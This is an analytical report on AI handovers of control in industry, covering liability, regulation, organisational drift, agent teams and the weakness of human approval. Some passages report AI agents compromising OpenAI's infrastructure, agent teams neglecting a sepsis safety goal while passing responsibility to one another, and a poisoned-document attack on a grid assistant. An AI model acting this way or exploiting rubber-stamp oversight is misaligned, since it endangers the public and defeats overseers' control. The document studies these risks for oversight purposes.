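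| It pays only for its own losses | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | Hands over control |
| It pays for all the harm | $3 million | −$1 million | Keeps control |
| It is liable for all the harm but has only $100 million to lose | $1 million | $1 million | Hands over control |

The expected loss to society from accidents is $3 million a year in every row, which is more than the handover saves. Full liability discourages the handover by making the firm bear this loss, but only if the firm can pay. A firm with $100 million would go bankrupt after the accident, and the victims would share what was left. The legal economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. With these figures, liability deters only firms that have at least $200 million to lose.

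It also deters only if the victims can prove their case. Let q be the chance that they do, and suppose the firm is rich. Its expected cost is then

1% × ($50 million + q × $250 million)

This exceeds the $2 million saving only when q is above 60 per cent. If the firm kept no record of what its AI did, q may well be lower than that, unless the law makes the firm liable without proof of fault. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar weakness in their argument. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was to blame, but researchers still dispute how much harm social media feeds have caused. In social media, market pressure did not protect the public, regulators were slow, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Some uses of AI will resemble transport and others social media.

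A rich firm that was certain to be held liable for an accident could still misjudge how likely one was. It would go ahead with the handover if it believed the yearly chance was below 0.67 per cent, but it could not tell from an operating record of realistic length whether the chance was 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent.

Liability can also make a handover safer without preventing it. Suppose an independent interlock costs $0.6 million a year and cuts the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. A firm that pays only for its own losses wouldn't install it, because its expected losses would fall by only $0.4 million. A fully liable firm would install it, because its expected losses would fall by $2.4 million, and the handover would then be worth $0.8 million a year to the firm and to society. Even the firm with $100 million, whose liability is too weak to stop a bad handover, would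 install the interlock, because its expected losses would fall by $0.8 million.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention one kind of deployer that no court could discipline, a company so large that its failure would bring down much of society. Their example is a company whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device and wipes people's data. They argue that governments should prevent such concentration of power, which they consider a bigger problem than the AI accident.

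### Insurers and their exclusions

A government could require the $100 million firm to insure against the whole $300 million, so that its premium would reflect even the liability it can't afford. An insurer that knew the odds would charge at least $3 million a year, and the handover would no longer be profitable. If the firm installed the interlock, the insurer could charge as little as $0.6 million.

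Some insurers have preferred not to cover the risk. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for management and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI. These clauses could be in few policies or many, and Verisk's wording would probably not affect a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, because it generates no text or images.

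An insurance exclusion restrains a rich firm because the firm would have to pay the $250 million itself. It has much less effect on a firm with little to lose. That firm drops its cover and goes ahead with the handover, and no insurer with money at stake inspects its interlocks any more. Widespread exclusions could therefore leave the riskiest handovers to the companies least able to pay for the damage.

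### Power utilities

Power utilities are among the most cautious adopters in 2026. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that they use AI mainly to forecast demand and prioritize equipment maintenance, and that results that are uneven or can't be audited limit wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could later trace what information an AI had used, what it had done and why. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* also lists uses in weather forecasting, managing trees near power lines, and demand response. Demand response is closer to control because it can involve software turning down customers' equipment when the grid is short of power.

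New York's utilities fit this description. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping, and spotting equipment problems before they affect customers. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone images of vegetation, and National Grid has a system that looks for spare capacity on the network for large new customers. The AI does not operate the grid in any of these examples.

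On 17 September, the New York Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list, within 60 days, every use of AI in their operations. Utility Dive reports that the commission fears invented outputs, cyberattacks, wrong settings and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. It also wants the utilities' AI policies, which it will compare with accepted standards. The order covers systems that make predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, so a complete list would show where a forecast has begun to trigger an action.

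The order poses a problem for the restraint view, because a regulator that has to ask what AI the utilities use can't have been holding them back by regulating it. Older duties to keep the power on may have held them back, but so may economics. A utility with no competitors doesn't have to keep up with anyone. Regulators usually base its prices on its costs, so customers eventually get much of any saving, while managers take the blame for a blackout. The performance view also predicts that utilities will stop at advice if good forecasts bring most of the benefit, as at Santee Cooper. Utilities are cautious, but reliability duties, economics and the performance view could each explain why.

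The lack of records makes utilities reluctant to hand over more control, but it also means that they already depend on systems whose behaviour they could not explain after a failure.

The federal government is pushing for more AI on the grid. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission pays for tools that manage grid operations, speed up studies of new connections and support operators in real time, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026). The support tools still only advise operators, but operators who get good advice every few seconds will soon ask, as Google's operators did, why a person has to carry it out.

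### Executives who say no

Caution can also come from employees' fear of being blamed for a purchase. In an article for LSE Business Review, Tse and Karimov describe companies where the assessment team agrees that an AI product is sound, but no member is willing to vouch for buying it. Whoever recommends the product takes the blame if it fails, while most of the gain from a success goes to the company. Data scientists who are unsure whether the vendor will survive, or whether the model will cope with live data, find it safer to refuse. In some companies, a team that had failed to get its own model above 60 per cent accuracy would not believe a vendor who offered 85 per cent.

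Tse and Karimov draw on their dealings with clients and give no figures, so it's hard to know how common this is. The incentive they describe would block good handovers as well as bad ones. An executive who approves the $2 million handover might get a slightly larger bonus, while an accident could end their career, even if the risk of one were tiny. The incentive also depends on what the company punishes. At Meta, which had targets for using agents, an engineer who avoided them was the one who had to justify the choice.

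In 2025 S&P Global found that 42 per cent of the companies it surveyed had abandoned most of their AI initiatives, up from 17 per cent a year earlier. The research firm Gartner predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40 per cent of projects involving AI agents by the end of 2027, because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. Of these reasons, only inadequate risk controls supports the restraint view. Dropping an agent because it costs too much fits the performance view. The survey covers AI of every kind, and Gartner's figure is a forecast, so neither shows how often firms took control away from agents that were already working.

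### The EU's rules for critical infrastructure

Narayanan and Kapoor name the European Union's AI Act as one of the things slowing adoption. The Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It allows such systems, but the supplier must manage the risks, test and document the system, make it keep logs, and design it so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The deployer must assign competent people to oversee the system and must keep the logs for at least six months, which would partly solve the utilities' problem of reconstructing what an AI did.

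This means people must supervise the system but don't have to approve its actions. In most infrastructure cases, the supplier also checks its own compliance, with no outside examiner. If a system doesn't comply, national authorities can order it off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

The Act is less clear about an AI that runs the equipment in normal operation. Its definition of a safety component includes any part whose failure endangers people or property, which would cover an AI that controls a town's water pumps. But the preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect it but that it doesn't need in order to function, such as water pressure monitors. If courts follow the preamble, an alarm could face stricter rules than the controller it monitors. A distillation column like the one at Yokkaichi would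 not be on the infrastructure list, because making butadiene isn't one of the listed services.

The best-known law on this kind of handover has not yet held any back, because these duties have not started. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but during 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A private utility that installs a system before the duties start can mostly avoid them until it makes a significant change to the design, which gives it a reason to hurry.

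### Three American bills

Some American regulators can already stop a handover in their own field. The Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices that contain AI, and California requires permits for driverless cars. No federal law gives regulators that power over AI in general, but members of Congress had put forward three proposals by early December 2026.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills would override stronger state laws.

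| Bill and sponsors | What the government could block | Who would evaluate the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Models it finds dangerous, though with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | The release of any advanced model that it has not approved | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | The release of unacceptably dangerous models, and growth in capabilities beyond set limits | Government evaluators inside the companies |

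The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in regulating work inside the laboratories. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. The regulator could require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Companies that broke the rules could face civil penalties, and the government could use emergency powers against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Those powers would take effect almost at once, and most of the other measures after 18 months.

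The bills mostly control which models companies may build and release, and have much less to do with where customers use them. If a regulator approved a model, nothing in these powers would obviously stop a water company from letting it run the pumps. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under that definition, the $300 million accident in the liability calculation would count only if it killed or seriously injured that many people. That version also applied only to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it left states free to regulate deployment, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. The learned controllers in today's plants are trained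 with far less computation than that.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could affect customers more. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If the developer had to pay the $250 million, the firm in the calculation would still expect to lose only $0.5 million a year and would still want the handover. The developer, though, would now expect to lose $2.5 million a year from this one customer. It could forbid the use in its terms, or add the expected loss to its price, in which case the firm would keep control. The large developers also have far more than $100 million to lose. But a developer often can't see what its model controls, so it may not know which customers to charge.

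The Trump administration already has a framework for approving AI models, which *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system. As of mid-October the administration had not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as a way to put this practice into law.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose licensing, although their own view relies on regulation. In a later essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, they argue that restrictions on release would gain only a few months, because openly available models are not far behind the best ones, and that governments would then demand ever wider powers. They would rather strengthen the hospitals, schools and power grids that a misused model might harm. They also concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since attackers don't need a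 safety department's approval to use AI.

The November elections improved the bills' prospects. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they think voters gave Congress a mandate to act on AI. But it usually takes 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and President Trump could veto any bill that passes. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor so far.

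### Do AI agents spread faster?

Critics think the history of electricity is a poor guide to AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply, compares AI with smartphones, search engines and social media, which spread in years rather than decades. Factories had to be rebuilt for electric motors, but a firm can give an agent work through software it already has.

The two sides disagree about how to measure this. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey finding that 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a survey of individuals leaves out AI that companies build into their own systems, and probably misses the heaviest users. The figures are also more than two years old and date from before agents did much office work.

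The critics' best example is programming, where adoption took a couple of years. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. By 2026 some companies wrote very little code by hand, and Claude was writing about 90 per cent of Claude Code, the tool programmers use to run it.

A defender of the restraint view can answer that they would expect AI to spread fastest in programming, where tests catch many errors before they do harm, a programmer can undo a change, and no regulator has to approve it. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted slow adoption most firmly for highly consequential tasks, and utilities and chemical plants in 2026 still fit that prediction. They also said it would count against their view if adoption became so rapid that regulators could act only when it was too late, since safety rules would then be harder to apply. In 2025 they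 knew of no such case in consequential work.

AI research may be the first field to be handed over to AI systems. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing several times as much work as its research staff. A month earlier, the company had found that agents had compromised its infrastructure. No law had required anyone outside the company to approve the agents' access.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about the pace of adoption, and argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions rather than AI itself. This distinction matters a great deal for forecasts of what AI will eventually do, but less for predicting who will control a power grid next year, because institutions make that decision.

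But institutions can apply caution only to decisions that reach them. A utility may spend two years working with engineers, lawyers and a regulator to decide whether a learned controller can operate a breaker. Meanwhile, a maintenance planner can connect an agent to the work-order system in an afternoon without anyone consulting an insurer.

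## The view that organisations drift into handing over control

On the drift view, many handovers happen through small changes made by several people. Each change is sensible given what that person knows, but together they give an AI authority that nobody would have approved in one go. The process might start when a maintenance planner connects an agent to the work-order system to get help with paperwork, with no intention of giving it control of a plant. The view comes from safety science, the study of how accidents happen in industries such as shipping, chemicals and aviation, and its main ideas are decades older than AI agents.

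### Rasmussen's boundaries

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, designed safety systems for hazardous plants and later studied the companies that ran them. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: the point where the firm goes out of business, the point where the workload is more than staff will accept, and the point where the work is no longer safe. People have a lot of freedom inside these boundaries because no instruction covers every situation, and they keep trying small variations.

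Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, so these variations move the work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. A safety campaign can counter these pressures, but only while it continues.

Safeguards can hide how close the third boundary is. Suppose a dangerous command reaches the equipment only if a reviewer misses it, the permissions allow it and an interlock fails, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of happening. One dangerous command in 1,000 then gets through. At five such commands a year, the plant can expect an accident every 200 years. If the reviewer stops checking, the expected interval falls to 20 years, though nothing visible changes. If another department then widens the permissions, believing that someone still reviews the commands, the interval falls to two years. Rasmussen argues that how far one person can safely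 go depends on what people elsewhere have already done, which that person usually can't see. He expects safeguards in such systems to decay wherever cost pressure dominates.

His main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sailed with its bow doors open and capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the accident through many separate decisions. The shipyard had added equipment, lorries carried excess loads, passenger numbers exceeded the limit, and managers had transferred the ship to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure. Each department was trying to keep its own costs down. Rasmussen argues that in a company like this, preventing one crew member's mistake only postpones the accident until someone makes another.

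### Normalised deviance and normal accidents

The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people fail to notice that they are moving closer to disaster. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing seven astronauts, after hot gas escaped through a booster joint that rubber rings should have sealed. Engineers had found gas damage to the rings after earlier flights. The design allowed for no damage, but those shuttles had returned safely, so the engineers analysed the damage, judged it tolerable and came to expect it. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. The people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures, and each safe flight seemed to confirm their judgement.

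Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, thought that some accidents can happen without drift. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants, will eventually have serious accidents even if everyone does their job. Complex means that parts interact in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, and tightly coupled means that each event leads to the next with no slack in which to stop it. Perrow also argued that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding interactions.

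An AI agent can increase both. It connects systems that used to be separate, such as fault reports, stock control and the inspection calendar, so an error in one can spread to the others. Waiting for human approval gives the system slack, so removing that wait tightens the coupling.

### How an agent could come to run a plant's maintenance

The sequence below is invented, but each step is ordinary. The planner's agent reads fault reports and drafts 400 work orders a month.

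| Change | What the manager sees | What nobody records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The planner approves every order during a trial | Six corrections a month | How long she looks at each order, and which errors she misses |
| The agent issues routine orders without approval | A shorter backlog | Who decided what counts as routine, and errors in orders that nobody reads |
| It gains permission to order parts and move inspections | Fewer interruptions | What the permissions allow in combination, such as delaying the test of a safety valve |
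| One of two planners moves to another job | A lower wage bill | What she knew about which faults are urgent |

By the end, the agent decides when technicians test the plant's safety equipment. The manager approved some of the steps, but never that.

The second change is the most misleading, because the planner's approvals were also the plant's only measure of the agent's errors. Suppose the agent handles 400 orders a month, 90 per cent of them routine, and makes mistakes in 1.5 per cent of orders, routine or not. It still makes six mistakes a month, but the planner now reads only the 40 orders that aren't routine and finds a mistake about every seven weeks. The agent therefore appears ten times more reliable on the manager's chart, which the manager could mistake for a good reason to widen its permissions.

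Accidents would correct this impression too slowly. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious accident starts at 0.01 per cent and six changes each double it. The chance is then 0.64 per cent, 64 times the original, yet the plant still has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding a serious accident for the next three years.

Organisations sometimes plan to drop approval rather than drift into it, as at Yokkaichi, where it was a stage of the project. The next section covers how often users of real agents stop approving individual actions.

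### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-documented case of automation gaining authority in this way is Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which was not AI. MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers had written, but it could push an airliner's nose down without a command from the pilots. Official investigators later obtained the emails of the people who gave it that power. MCAS contributed to the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

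Boeing was under pressure from Airbus, whose new A320neo competed with the 737. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the 737 MAX without simulator training. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, required such training. Southwest had 200 of the aircraft on firm order.

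The MAX had larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions, and MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. At first it acted only at high speeds, in conditions airline flights rarely encounter, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries and regions, describes a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

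Extending existing software was a natural way to fix a handling problem, but Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a part failed. On any flight, MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

| Who | What they did | What they did not know |
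| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's chief project engineer | Approved the redesign | That MCAS used a single sensor and could activate repeatedly |
| FAA officials responsible for the pilots' manual | Let Boeing remove MCAS from it, hours after Boeing approved the redesign | That Boeing had given MCAS more power |
| The Lion Air crew on the fatal flight | Struggled against MCAS more than 20 times | That the previous crew had stopped it with two switches |

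The airline played a small but necessary part in the Lion Air crash. A mechanic had fitted a faulty second-hand sensor the day before, and the captain of the previous flight reported the warnings but not that using switches had saved the aircraft.

Courthouse News reported that FAA flight-test staff knew about the redesign, but that the certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general they had not known. The FAA had also delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives. At least four of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to share the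 result.

Everyone could do this while largely complying with the rules. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in it led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. The international panel found that the rule for modified aircraft handled single changes well but not their cumulative effects. The 737 had been accumulating changes since 1967.

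But drift doesn't explain everything. Boeing employees agreed in 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and training. Boeing had also built a version for a military tanker that used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, so a safer design was available. The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, describes this as a culture of concealment, which implies deliberate choices. Competition with Airbus explains why Boeing was keen to avoid simulator training. Drift better explains how the chief project engineer could approve a more powerful MCAS without understanding it.

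### The nearest person takes the blame

Boeing counted on pilots to correct any MCAS malfunction, although most of them had never heard of the system. After the crashes, some commentators blamed the pilots, but the Lion Air captain had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) summarises her argument that in an automated system, the nearest person absorbs the blame and the machine escapes scrutiny. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) quotes her explanation of how this happens with autopilots. Regulators certify the autopilot, but not how it and the pilot work together. If the aircraft crashes even though the autopilot worked as certified, the pilot is the only part left that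 can have failed.

Approving an AI's actions can put a person in the same position. Suppose the maintenance agent is right about 99 per cent of yes-or-no decisions, the planner alone would be right about 90 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the agent is right about 11 times out of 12. If both kinds of error are equally harmful and the planner can't tell when the agent is wrong, her best policy is to approve everything, even though her name will be on the roughly one order in 100 that is wrong. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) finds the same result in a model of a control-room operator whose alarm system is much more accurate than the operator. Someone who rationally always follows the system has no causal responsibility for the outcome, but the organisation may still hold them responsible.

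*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue, but often not the most to blame. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when a rule requires a human in the loop but that person can only rubber-stamp the output.

Blaming the operator also lets drift continue. Rasmussen observes that nobody follows every instruction, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. An investigator can therefore nearly always find someone who broke a rule, and accident reviews often attribute 70 to 80 per cent of cases to human error. If the plant dismisses the planner after an accident, the agent still has the same permissions. Some operators are negligent, though, and the idea of a moral crumple zone doesn't by itself help identify them.

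### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Responsibility can also get lost between AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager agent divided a software project among eight coding agents. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents could not fully meet both goals.

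Teams gave up more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 5 or less for the remaining two.

The transcripts suggest that much of this came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. Those that did discover this were less likely to fix it, and some argued that it was another agent's job or not really a problem. The gap averaged 24 points across all five models, but it shrank to 4 when Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs that were alike in whether agents tested the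 program, discovered the problem and tried to fix it. They didn't control these behaviours directly, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the drop.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable:

- having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems;
- telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system;
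- making coders report concerns to the manager.

A group chat helped with some models. The most reliable remedy had two parts: the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work, and one coder served as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Together they raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points over ordinary teams. The lead made testing and repair more likely, while the specification seems to have made the other agents more cautious.

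In a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap. The three behaviours accounted for about 16 per cent of it, which could be due to chance, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap instead of the largest. A company therefore can't assume that a model that behaves well alone, or in one team, will behave well in another team.

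These projects were too short to show drift over months or years, but they show how a group can produce a dangerous result when each member does its part and nobody is in charge of the whole. If human organisations work similarly, a plant would gain more from giving one person authority over all of an agent's permissions than from telling everyone that safety is their job.

### Does drift predict anything?

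Critics can object that drift, though easy to find after an accident, is hard to use for predicting one. Suppose investigators find a relaxed safety check at every plant that has had an accident, but 90 per cent of plants without accidents have relaxed one too. Finding a relaxed check then raises the odds of an accident by only about 11 per cent. Rasmussen's remark that nobody follows the rules exactly implies that relaxed checks are common everywhere. Perrow's theory is even harder to test, because a complex plant that has never had an accident may not have had one yet.

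Some organisations also run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short, crowded deck. They found overlapping checks, constant training and junior sailors with the authority to stop a landing. Researchers call such groups *high-reliability organisations*. Airlines run complex, tightly coupled systems and have strong reasons to cut costs, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review cites a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. At the time of the review, airline accidents in the United States had killed one passenger in more than ten years.

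A defender of the drift view can reply that these organisations constantly counteract drift through incident reports, independent investigators and repeated training. Few companies that use AI agents have anything comparable, and aviation's good record did not stop the MAX from entering service. The reply is fair, but it weakens the theory. If drift happens unless something prevents it, the theory's defenders can predict accidents only by specifying in advance what is enough to prevent it.

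Rasmussen does make some testable claims. He expects people to use up any extra safety margin, as drivers may do by driving faster when they have better brakes. If he is right, planners at a plant that adds an automatic filter to its maintenance agent should start checking less. He recommends showing people where the boundary is and letting them practise near it, which he thinks may also make the work more efficient. For the agent, this could mean permissions that expire unless someone renews them, and a monthly check of a random sample of the orders that nobody otherwise reads. The sample would restore the measure of errors that the plant lost when it stopped requiring approval.

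Records could also help to distinguish drift from a handover based on performance. If an owner extends an agent's authority because it works well, the records should show that someone measured its errors before each extension and who approved it. Permissions that have drifted will have grown without measurement or approval. If New York's regulator asks its utilities for a second list of their AI systems a year from now, it could compare the two lists and ask who approved each change.

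## Whether human supervisors keep real control after a handover

A planner who has to approve every work order has formal authority over the maintenance agent. Her real authority depends on whether she would notice a dangerous order and stop it in time. If the agent proposes e dangerous orders a year and she stops a share c of them, the number that reach the plant is

e × (1 − c)

If c is close to 1, as the performance view assumes, the plant gives up very little by letting the agent write the orders. If c is close to 0, as the drift view predicts, the agent already runs the maintenance and the person "in the loop" is a formality. Like the performance view, the EU's AI Act and OpenAI's terms of use depend on c being fairly high, because both rely on people to catch the AI's mistakes.

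### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument for expecting a low c. She argued that designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, but can automate only the parts they understand well enough. The operator keeps the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

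Watching and taking over are both harder than the original job. People are poor at watching for rare events. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts experiments from 1948 to 1950 in which Norman Mackworth found that people's ability to detect rare signals fell steeply within half an hour. Taking over requires manual skill and an up-to-date sense of what the process is doing. People get both from running the process, which the automation now does. They also have to take over when something has already gone wrong. And if the owner installed a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on operator training, because its operators get the least practice.

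Before the AI took over at Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the two valves about 35,000 times a year across all shifts. If the AI fails in a snowstorm, whoever takes over will face an unstable column with far less recent practice. Something similar happened on Air France flight 447 in 2009, when the autopilot disengaged over the Atlantic and pilots with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions lost control. The crash killed all 228 people on board.

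In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that AI agents make the supervisor's job even harder. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts. Experienced developers assume that the agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

Bainbridge's argument is about how much the supervisor adds, not whether automation makes an operation safer overall. Airlines automated most of flying and still became much safer. An out-of-practice pilot with a good autopilot may well be safer than a practised pilot without one.

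### Doctors with faulty AI advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and to disregard evidence against it. People with this bias may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the system gave no warning. In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the problems it failed to flag, while people without the aid missed 3 per cent.

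Most recent trials of professionals come from medicine. In 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent consulted ChatGPT.

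Wrong AI suggestions mislead experienced supervisors too, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

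Giving people evidence to check can backfire. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. The AI raised overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. In 48 cases, though, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the AI's sources seemed to support its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The doctors judged whether a source was supportive, so some of this gap may reflect harder questions. But a planner who sees a dangerous work order with a plausible citation to the pump manual would face the same temptation to trust the AI.

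Other studies found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and adopting its error did harm in 12 of those 120. That is 0.2 per cent of all observations, but 10 per cent of those where the AI was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

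Much of the disagreement comes from how often the AI was wrong. The researchers planted errors in half the cases in Pakistan and in 30 per cent of the later mammograms, whereas the lung AI made mistakes in about 2 per cent of observations. A hospital would soon drop an AI that was wrong half the time, so the planted errors overstate the harm to patients, e × (1 − c). They may also overstate c, because people find it harder to stay alert for errors that occur in one case in fifty than for errors that occur in half of cases.

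A person approving an agent's commands is probably in a worse position than these doctors, who had the whole case in front of them and could form their own opinion. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical control room where an attacker has altered a document that a power grid's AI assistant relies on. The assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks like normal procedure. The operator, short of time and tired of alerts, accepts it.

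### How people supervise AI agents

The largest body of data on supervising agents comes from Anthropic and covers its coding agent, Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for whole pieces of work.

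A 97 per cent approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that people are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 per cent of commands if only 3 per cent were bad. To find out what users miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 per cent of these commands. The share they blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

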